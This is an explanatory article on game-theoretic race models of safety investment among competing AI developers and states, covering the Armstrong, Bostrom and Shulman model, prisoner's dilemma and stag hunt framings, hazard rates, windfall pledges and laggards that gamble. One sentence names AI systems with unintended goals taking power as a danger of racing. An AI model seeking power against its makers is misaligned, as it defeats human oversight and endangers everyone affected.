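# Formal race models of safety investment among competing AI developers

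## What a race model contains

Race models are small game-theoretic models in which rival AI developers compete to be first and can move faster by taking less care. Researchers use them to study a common worry in the industry, that a lab that slows down to make its systems safe may hand the lead to a rival that does not. The worry became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several competing companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms could manage such a slowdown without a government to enforce it, given that each may expect its rival to press ahead.

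Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the founding model in 2013, and much of the later work varies its assumptions. A researcher chooses values for the stakes and the odds, then uses the model to work out how much care self-interested developers would take. The result depends on the chosen values, so it is not a forecast.

### Two labs and two speeds

In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players, here two AI labs, make the choices. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which in the simplest race is a single choice between developing carefully and developing fast. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. If the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is the average over the possible results, weighted by probability.

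*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, sets up such a game between two countries racing to build AI that can stand in for human thinking at most or all economic and military tasks. The same arithmetic applies to two labs, though their stakes may be quite different. The winner receives a payoff A. The loser receives a smaller payoff B, which is still positive because the loser gets to use the technology too. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If one goes fast and the other is careful, the careful one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

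The table below uses the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.1 and c = 2. Each cell gives Lab 1's payoff, then Lab 2's.

| | Lab 2 careful | Lab 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 0.8, 7.2 |
| **Lab 1 fast** | 7.2, 0.8 | 4, 4 |

If Lab 2 is careful, Lab 1 gets 7.2 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If Lab 2 goes fast, Lab 1 gets 4 by going fast and 0.8 by being careful. Going fast is better for Lab 1 whatever Lab 2 does, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same is true for Lab 2. Both go fast and get 4 each, although each would prefer the 6 it would get if both were careful. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

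The outcome in which both players go fast is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome.

How far the result depends on the numbers is easy to work out. Against a careful rival, going fast raises a lab's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. Going fast also brings on the cost c. The net gain is therefore

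(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

In the example, the gain is 0.4 × 8 − 2 = 1.2, so the dilemma holds. If c rises to 4, the gain becomes negative. Neither lab then wants to be the first to abandon mutual care, so "both careful" becomes an equilibrium. "Both fast" is still an equilibrium too, which makes this a coordination game, in which each lab wants to do what the other does but has difficulty being confident that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when the players agree that the danger outweighs the prize, they mainly need a way to verify each other's conduct.

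The outcome here depends heavily on the assumption that a single fast lab brings on the whole cost c, so once one lab has gone fast, the damage is the same whatever the other does. If c is 100 in the example, two fast labs get −94 each, but a lab that switched to care on its own would get −97.2, so "both fast" remains an equilibrium even when the disaster is that costly. Suppose instead that each fast lab adds its own cost of 4. A lab facing a fast rival then gets −2 by going fast and −1.2 by staying careful. Care is now the better choice in every case, and there is no race. Abraham and colleagues list the single-lab assumption among those that other researchers might want to change.

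### A dispute about the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that advocates of racing have the payoffs wrong. Like Abraham and colleagues, they write mainly about states. They start with the prisoner's dilemma as an advocate of racing would draw it, then revise it three times. Only the order of the payoffs within a column matters.

| Outcome for one player | Advocate's view | With the dangers of a race | With a less certain prize | With the gains of cooperation |
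|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this player races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Race models lower the payoff of a mutual race because a race raises several dangers at once. AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended might take power. A state or group might misuse systems that work as intended, or a country that expects to lose might start a war to prevent it. Technical safety research deals directly only with the first danger, and a race leaves less time for that research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability.

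The next revision concerns the prize. Advocates suppose that the winner could dominate everyone else, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this may require a lead of many steps over the runner-up, and that a rival can shorten the lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre.

After those two revisions, racing is no longer strictly better in every case, but it is never worse. It ties with restraint at 3 against a restrained rival and wins by 1 to 0 against a racing one. The case for restraint therefore depends on the final column, where the paper raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because of the benefits of cooperating on safety and because it argues that mutual restraint need not make war more likely. That turns the game into a stag hunt, the same kind of coordination problem as before, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint and racing is the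 best reply to racing. The value of 5 is open to doubt if rivals could not verify an agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a player should do if its rival were certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to start. Modeling that effect requires a game that unfolds over time, because in a table of simultaneous choices neither player can respond to the other.

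### Races that unfold over time

Economists modelled patent races for decades before anyone applied race models to AI. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm spends a sum at the start and finishes at a random date, which tends to come sooner the more it spends. The first firm to finish wins the patent. With more firms, each one spends less, yet the invention arrives earlier. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), objected that a contest like Loury's is hardly a race, because past research does not improve a firm's present chances and so no firm can pull ahead. In their own model experience accumulates, and even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out if it has no way to leap past the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than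 the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. All of these models include rivals and a reward for speed, but none includes a shared disaster, and firms can lose only the money they spend.

When play extends over time, the condition that no player gains by changing its choice must be made stricter. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two firms racing for a patent that would repay the research costs of one firm but not of two. Suppose the firm that started later vows to continue no matter what. If the early firm takes the vow as fixed, its best reply is to quit, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which the late firm drives out the leader. But the vow isn't credible, because the early firm will be the first to gain enough experience that continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on, the early firm will stay and the late firm will lose money. Foreseeing this, the late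 firm drops out at the start.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats of this kind. Each strategy must cover every situation that could arise, including those that never do, and no player can gain by deviating in any of them. Fudenberg and Koh mostly use a narrower concept, the Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race. In their model, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety reached so far. A firm can therefore respond to a broken promise only if the breach changed the state, as a sprint does by raising the sprinter's capability.

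When a race runs over time, so does the danger, and modellers measure it with a hazard rate: the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Fudenberg and colleagues had used the same quantity for good news, the chance that a firm makes its discovery in the next instant. Hazards add up over time in a way that probabilities do not. If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the probability of a disaster by time T is

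P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and implies a probability of about 11 percent that the event occurs. By the same formula, a hazard of 5 percent a month adds up to 1.2 over two years and implies a probability of about 70 percent.

Gan separates two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. If all the danger were state hazard at a constant level, slower development would raise the total risk, because the dangerous period would last longer. Slowing down helps when the extra months produce enough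 safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure.

Players may also differ in what they know. Public information is visible to every player, while private information is known to only one, such as the true strength of a model it has not released. With private information, a strategy is a rule for what the player does given each thing it might learn. Abraham and colleagues make everything public except the rival's choice. In one version of their game, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. They find that a longer delay makes firms more tempted to break away from a joint slowdown.

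### The choices that separate the models

Two careful researchers can reach opposite conclusions from their race models, usually because of one of a few decisions they made before doing any mathematics.

Race models differ in whether the fastest developer wins for certain or is only more likely to win. How surely a small advantage in performance wins the race is called decisiveness. In the founding model the best performer always wins, so even the smallest lead can be worth sacrificing safety for. Gan instead uses a contest in which arriving earlier improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. In the two-lab example, x sets the decisiveness. When c is 2, going fast against a careful rival is no longer worthwhile once the careful lab has more than a one-in-four chance of winning.

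Who suffers the disaster matters just as much, because a selfish lab weighs only the harm that falls on itself. In most race models, the harm falls partly on the lab that caused it and partly on others. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss. Gan calls the part that falls on others the hazard externality. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and leave out the harm to everyone else, but they note that firms that counted this harm would find restraint easier to sustain. The founding model adds enmity, the extent to which a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe.

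Modellers must also decide whether the race has a finish. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of the decisive technology as a single event that ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. Firms earn profits continuously until a disaster stops everything, and a firm earns more when its own capability is higher and less when its rival's is. A lead therefore brings in extra income over time, which a rival can reduce by narrowing the gap. A firm can also change its speed at any moment in response to what the other has done. Fudenberg and Koh class the founding model among the games in which developers decide only once.

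The last modeling choice is whether developers give up speed for safety once or repeatedly. In a one-off model, a lab does so once, before a single finish. In practice, labs build successive generations of AI models, often with help from the previous one, and each generation may need its own precautions. Labs in Gan's model face a recurring tradeoff because chips used for safety research in a given month can't also train a stronger AI model or serve customers that month. However, the safety knowledge a lab gains now also lowers the hazard of every more capable system it builds later.

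## The racing-to-the-precipice model, solved step by step

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each of n teams one choice, a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build a powerful AI without precautions. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

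A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The winner's expected payoff is therefore its own s, and each loser's is (1 − e) times the winner's s.

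Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so µ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, most gaps between teams are too wide to close even by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, a team can close any gap by giving up a tenth of its precautions.

To find the Nash equilibrium, suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut may turn a loss into a win, but if the team was going to win anyway, it now wins with a slightly more dangerous AI. In equilibrium, either these two effects balance or the team is at full safety and has nothing to gain from a cut. The equilibrium safety level depends on how likely a small cut is to change the winner, which depends on what the teams know.

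### Nobody knows how capable anyone is

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to reality when they wrote. Developers knew their own budgets and staff, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

With nothing to tell them apart, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε changes the result only for a team that was behind its best rival by less than ε. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, the chance that the team's own capability falls in the strip of width ε just below it is ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/µ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and each of those wins is now less safe by ε. Setting the two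 equal gives

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. If every team were above this level, each would gain by cutting, and if every team were below it, each would gain by taking more care.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team's strategy is now a rule, s(x), that sets a safety level for every capability x it might have. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are less capable.

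A cut of ε carries the team past rivals who are slightly more capable. Those rivals also take slightly more care, so their scores rise with capability only at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule. The cut therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above the team's own, and the chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹].

Each extra win is worth es(x), because the rival just ahead takes almost the same care. The cost is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the lost safety in races the team would have won anyway. Equating gain and cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

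e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through zero solves this. Substituting s(x) = kx gives e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1), and the rule is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a limit of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They would rarely have won with a careful approach, so they have little to lose by being careless.

### Everyone knows everyone's capability

When capabilities are public, the leader will win, and how much care it can take without losing depends on Δ, the gap between it and the runner-up.

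Suppose the leader's safety is s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level this limit allows, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. Teams further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they put no extra pressure on the leader.

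The leader can't be more careful than this without losing to the runner-up. In equilibrium the runner-up's safety is Δ/e − Δ, or Δ(1 − e)/e, which makes its score equal to the leader's, and we assume that the leader wins ties. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If the leader raised its safety to 0.61, it would lose to a team with a safety of 0.3 and get 0.15 instead of 0.6. The runner-up gets 0.3 by losing and would get just under 0.3 by lowering its safety slightly and winning, so it has no reason to change.

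The argument has a gap, because a runner-up that is certain to lose is also indifferent among many lower levels of safety. In the example, if the runner-up dropped all precautions, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. Neither team could then gain by changing its choice alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, and a more dangerous one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to choose the safer one. It studies two teams in a contest where a higher score improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. This game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies (those without deliberate randomising). As the higher score comes closer to guaranteeing a win, the two teams' equilibrium safety levels approach Δ/e and Δ(1 − e)/e.

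### The probability of disaster

The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas have two cases, depending on whether µ is high enough for some winners to reach full safety.

| What teams know | Low µ | High µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
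| All capabilities | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, µ/(en) is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk is 0.

If each developer knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The winner's capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 2, which averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

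If both teams know both capability levels, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is more than 1 in a quarter of races, and those races are safe. In the other three quarters the average risk is 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

When capabilities are public, each team's average payoff is 7/24, or about 0.29. If both teams always took full care, the more capable one would still win and the average would be 1/2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams would be better off if they could commit to full care.

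### Why skill and low enmity reduce the risk

The next table applies the formulas to two teams with other values of µ and e.

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

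The risk falls as µ rises because a given cut in safety is less likely to change the winner. With µ at 4, the capabilities of two teams are usually too far apart for a small cut to matter, while the cut still makes every win more dangerous. As µ approaches zero, skill hardly matters and any difference in precautions decides the race, so the teams abandon all precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about µ, which mostly depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little. In the 2016 journal version, they made such advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

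Lower enmity reduces the risk because the advantage of winning over losing is es. A team that values a rival's success almost as much as its own has little reason to take risks to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources of enmity between states: an existing rivalry, and the harm that a rival's new technology would do to the loser's security. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

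Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states competing to build superintelligence and value a disaster at −C, so that it can be much worse than losing. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect a team's choices, so it's possible to rescale them until a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1 again. If a safe loss costs W compared with a safe win, the enmity on the old scale is

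e = W/(1 + C).

If a team gets nothing when a rival wins safely, W is 1. Enmity is then 1 if a disaster is no worse than losing, and 0.5 if a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. Teams become more careful if they mind losing less or fear disaster more, and the original model covers both cases.

Roussel and colleagues change the choices. A state can pause, which is safe, or race, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. By their formulas, a mutual pause is stable if C is above about 1.6, and a state would pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 8.9. In the founding model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal drop all precautions at any enmity above zero, because whichever team takes slightly fewer precautions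 wins. Roussel and colleagues don't allow such gradual cuts, and they make the result of the race uncertain, so a pause between equally capable states can last.

In one case, even tiny enmity leaves a substantial risk. When two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 2, the risk falls towards 1/12 as e approaches zero, but never below it. With very low enmity, a team's safety almost equals its capability until safety reaches 1, so all the weaker teams have scores close to zero. A tiny cut in safety then overtakes a large share of them, which makes up for how little each team cares about winning. If e is exactly zero, nobody has any reason to cut safety, and full safety is an equilibrium. This oddity comes from the rule that the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, where the outcome of the contest is uncertain, full safety returns as enmity disappears.

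### Pledging to share the prize

A contract could reduce enmity without changing how the rivals feel about each other. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this commitment to the race model.

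In their version the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Firms may like the causes that receive the money less than they like keeping it, so a donation has its own enmity, d. If d is 0, donated profits are as good as retained ones, and if d is 1, they are as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 1 − τd. When a rival wins safely, a losing firm gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part the winner keeps and τ(1 − d) from the part it donates. Taking out the common factor 1 − τd turns the loser's payoff into (1 − τd)(1 − e′), where

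e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The common factor reduces everyone's payoff in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect their choices. The pledge affects safety only by replacing e with e′, which is smaller whenever d is less than 1. With public capabilities, the leader's safety rises from Δ/e to Δ/e′.

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 each pledge half the prize, and regard donating that share as half as bad as losing it in a disaster. Then e′ is 2/3, and the probability of disaster when capabilities are public falls from 42 to 30 percent. Each firm's average payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.35, even though the winner gives away half its prize, because a disaster is less likely.

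If firms pledge the whole prize, e′ is 0 and no firm gains by beating a rival, so firms that know each other's capabilities take full care. Each then gets 1 − d, which is more than the 0.29 from an ordinary race if d is below about 0.71. Bova and colleagues find that this limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, since firms have less to lose by signing.

These firms sign before they know who is ahead. A leader might want to back out once it learns its position, so Bova and colleagues also ask which pledges a leader would accept then. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the leader's payoff without a pledge is 0.5. If d is also 0.5, a pledge of two thirds of the prize makes the leader fully safe and raises its payoff to 2/3. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing from a pledge and would rather not sign. Across much of the range they examine, firms are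 more willing to sign after they learn their positions than before, which suggests that few would want to withdraw.

All of this depends on every firm taking part. Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only if all competitors sign, so that none gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. They also assume the winner can divide the prize, but donating money would not remove enmity that comes from fear of the rival's military power or its control over the technology.

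Enforcement is also difficult, since a firm with such a large windfall may be able to disrupt legal proceedings. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* adds that a developer could argue in court that the other party's losses were too remote to justify compensation. It also advises against drafting the pledge as a pure gift, because courts might then be unable to order the firm to honour it.

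*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a voluntary pledge in October 2026 to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Only one firm made this pledge, and it does not depend on a windfall or on what competitors do. Even if both teams in the two-team example pledged 5 percent of the prize, with d at 0.5, enmity would fall only from 1 to about 0.97 and the risk from 41.7 to 40.8 percent.

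### How much depends on the assumptions

The rule that the smallest edge always wins is responsible for the bleakest result, that two equally capable teams abandon all precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a formula in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with the difference in scores:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × difference in scores)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0 the winner is random, and when m is 4 a lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning. If two equal teams know they are equal and both choose safety level s, a team that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by about mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the gain is about mεes/4. The cut also lowers the chance of a safe outcome by about ε/2, because a team's safety level matters only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance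 when s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 1, both teams settle at half safety when m is 4 and take full care when m is 2 or less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness always increases the risk when teams know nothing or know only their own capabilities, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one that is close to random. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and try to infer it for the atomic bomb from how certain the scientists sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American effort became faster and more willing to take risks. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which may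 explain the change.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a careless team that finished a dangerous AI earlier would be the winner. This excludes accidents during testing, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a losing team may go on to build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues count both teams' precautions, with a weight of γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. In the earlier example of two teams that know nothing, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, both teams take full care when only the winner's precautions matter. When both teams' precautions matter equally, each chooses half safety and the risk rises from 0 to 50 percent. At an enmity of 1, a team cares about its precautions only in the races it wins, where they now provide only half of the safety. Part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival, so it takes fewer precautions.

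The model also simplifies by having each team choose its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual process in which every team cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but they calculate only where it ends. A real developer could change course, for instance if its managers came to believe their work was dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, and the danger lasts only while at least one is still developing. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the competing firms advance the technology only a limited distance.

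The score c − s also means that precautions never help a team win. In online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that developers need some safety work to make a product function, since a system that lets useless or malicious programs spread inside it would not be very useful. Another reader pointed out that accidents and privacy breaches damage a company's reputation, while the model includes only the benefits of carelessness.

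The model can easily include a version of this objection. Suppose a team's AI needs a safety level of 0.5 to work, so the team gains nothing by cutting below that. In the example with public capabilities, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the runner-up can then no longer threaten to drop all its precautions. The leader can therefore set its safety level at 0.5 plus its lead, rather than just its lead, and the risk falls from 42 to about 11 percent.

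This is reassuring only to the extent that the work that makes a product useful also prevents disasters. A model that often ignores instructions will lose customers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. A model that behaves well in ordinary use but could cause a catastrophe in rare circumstances might sell well, so competition would still put protection against such catastrophes at risk.

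Above any such minimum, the founding model assumes that each further bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive and cite earlier work by Trager and others, in which teams choose more safety when early precautions slow them only a little and the last ones slow them a lot. They add that uncertainty about whether safety research works would have the opposite effect, because a cautious developer would invest less in precautions that might turn out to be useless.

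## How the size of a lead affects the leader's safety

In the founding model, when capabilities are public, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, so it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e. If a rival narrows the gap by 0.1, perhaps by stealing some of the leader's work, a leader already below full safety lowers its safety level by another 0.1/e.

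The average lead is µ/(n + 1). This can be shown by placing n + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference µ and cutting the circle open at one of them. The other n points are now at random positions on a line of length µ, like the capabilities of n teams. They divide the line into n + 1 stretches with the same average length, and the lead is the stretch between the two highest points.

In the example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk was 5/12, although the average lead is 2/3. The risk is higher than 1/3, or one minus the average lead, because any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, so the excess in lopsided races can't offset the shortfall in close ones.

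In this model, a wider lead never makes the race more dangerous. This result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a runner-up that takes large risks to catch up does no harm unless it wins.

### Laggards that gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race in which the laggard can act before the leader has won. Two states are learning to use a dangerous technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. Each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Each state also decides every period whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better.

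A state's attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the game goes on. A state takes more risk by deploying at the limit of its knowledge than by deploying one level below it. A state at level 3 wins safely if it gets the chance to act. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

Suppose an attempt with the level 1 version has a chance p of ending the race, whether by victory or by disaster. The chance of disaster is d₁ for a state at level 2 and a larger d₀ for a state at level 1, which is working at its limit. If two states are tied at level 2 and both plan to wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing and expects −e/2. An attempt now risks a loss of 1 with probability d₁ but removes the expected loss of e/2 with probability p. It is worthwhile if

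pe > 2d₁.

Now put one state at level 1 and the other at level 2. If the laggard is almost certain to lose by waiting, it expects about −e, and an attempt at its limit is worthwhile if, roughly,

pe > d₀.

In one illustration, Stafford and colleagues set d₁ at 1 percent and d₀ at 11 percent. With p at 14 percent, tied states start deploying once enmity exceeds about 0.14, while a laggard does so only above about 0.8. This produces three ranges:

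- Below an enmity of 0.14, both states wait for level 3, and there is no danger whether they are tied or not.
- Between 0.14 and about 0.8, a laggard stays out, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- Above about 0.8, the laggard gambles, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

Each attempt by the laggard has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory. If the laggard caught up, the same attempt would have a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of victory. The leader may respond to the laggard's recklessness by taking more risk itself, in order to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

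Stafford and colleagues prove the general pattern for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and they find it more widely by computation. Where the model has several equilibria, they use the one with the least risk, so a real race could be riskier. Higher enmity never lowers the risk, but it makes a laggard dangerous only if the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working. A laggard too far behind to win by gambling gives up, and the danger is then often at its lowest. The pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

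Safety research can also backfire, because states can choose to wait instead of deploying. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, a state one level behind the leader stays out if deploying at the limit carries a disaster risk above about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too. Research that cut this risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy at their limits, raising the overall chance of disaster. Further safety improvements would then lower that chance.

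Stafford and colleagues mention two options for outsiders, helping a desperate laggard catch up or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard quits. They warn against treating either as general advice, since reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, states learn at a fixed speed, so a leader can use its lead to wait but not to do faster research.

### When each side would rather pause

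Roussel and colleagues also apply their choice between pausing and racing to states with unequal capabilities. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with a decisiveness of 1/σ. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's side of the gap if its rival pauses. As before, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage, and −C for a catastrophe.

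If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from P(same) to P(race). Each extra win is worth W, but every win now carries a 15 percent chance of losing 1 + C. The state prefers to pause if

0.15 × P(race) × (1 + C) ≥ W × [P(race) − P(same)].

If the rival races, a state that pauses lowers its chance of winning from P(same) to P(pause), but any win it does achieve is safe. It prefers to pause if

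0.15 × P(pause) × (1 + C) ≥ 0.85 × W × [P(same) − P(pause)].

The table shows the smallest cost of catastrophe, C, at which each state would pause when σ is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the laggard.

| State | Rival pauses, W = 1 | Rival races, W = 1 | Rival pauses, W = 0.7 | Rival races, W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader | any cost | 1.4 | any cost | 0.6 |
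| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent but the leader's only from 88 to 97 percent, a gain hardly worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

Whether a lead makes the world safer therefore depends on C. If W is 1 and C is 1.5, two equal states both race, and the risk is 15 percent. If one of them leads by 0.2, it pauses while the laggard races, and the risk falls to about 6 percent. If C is 3, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause with no risk, although a mutual race is also an equilibrium. A lead of 0.2 would then raise the risk from 0 to about 6 percent, because the laggard would no longer want to pause.

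These results depend heavily on W, the assumed size of the winner's advantage. In both conditions, the 1 + C needed for a pause is proportional to W. When C is 3, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 is enough to make the laggard pause again. Roussel and colleagues choose W instead of estimating it, and they give the same prize to a developer that wins narrowly as to one that wins by a wide margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning brings dominance, which is an argument for a smaller W.

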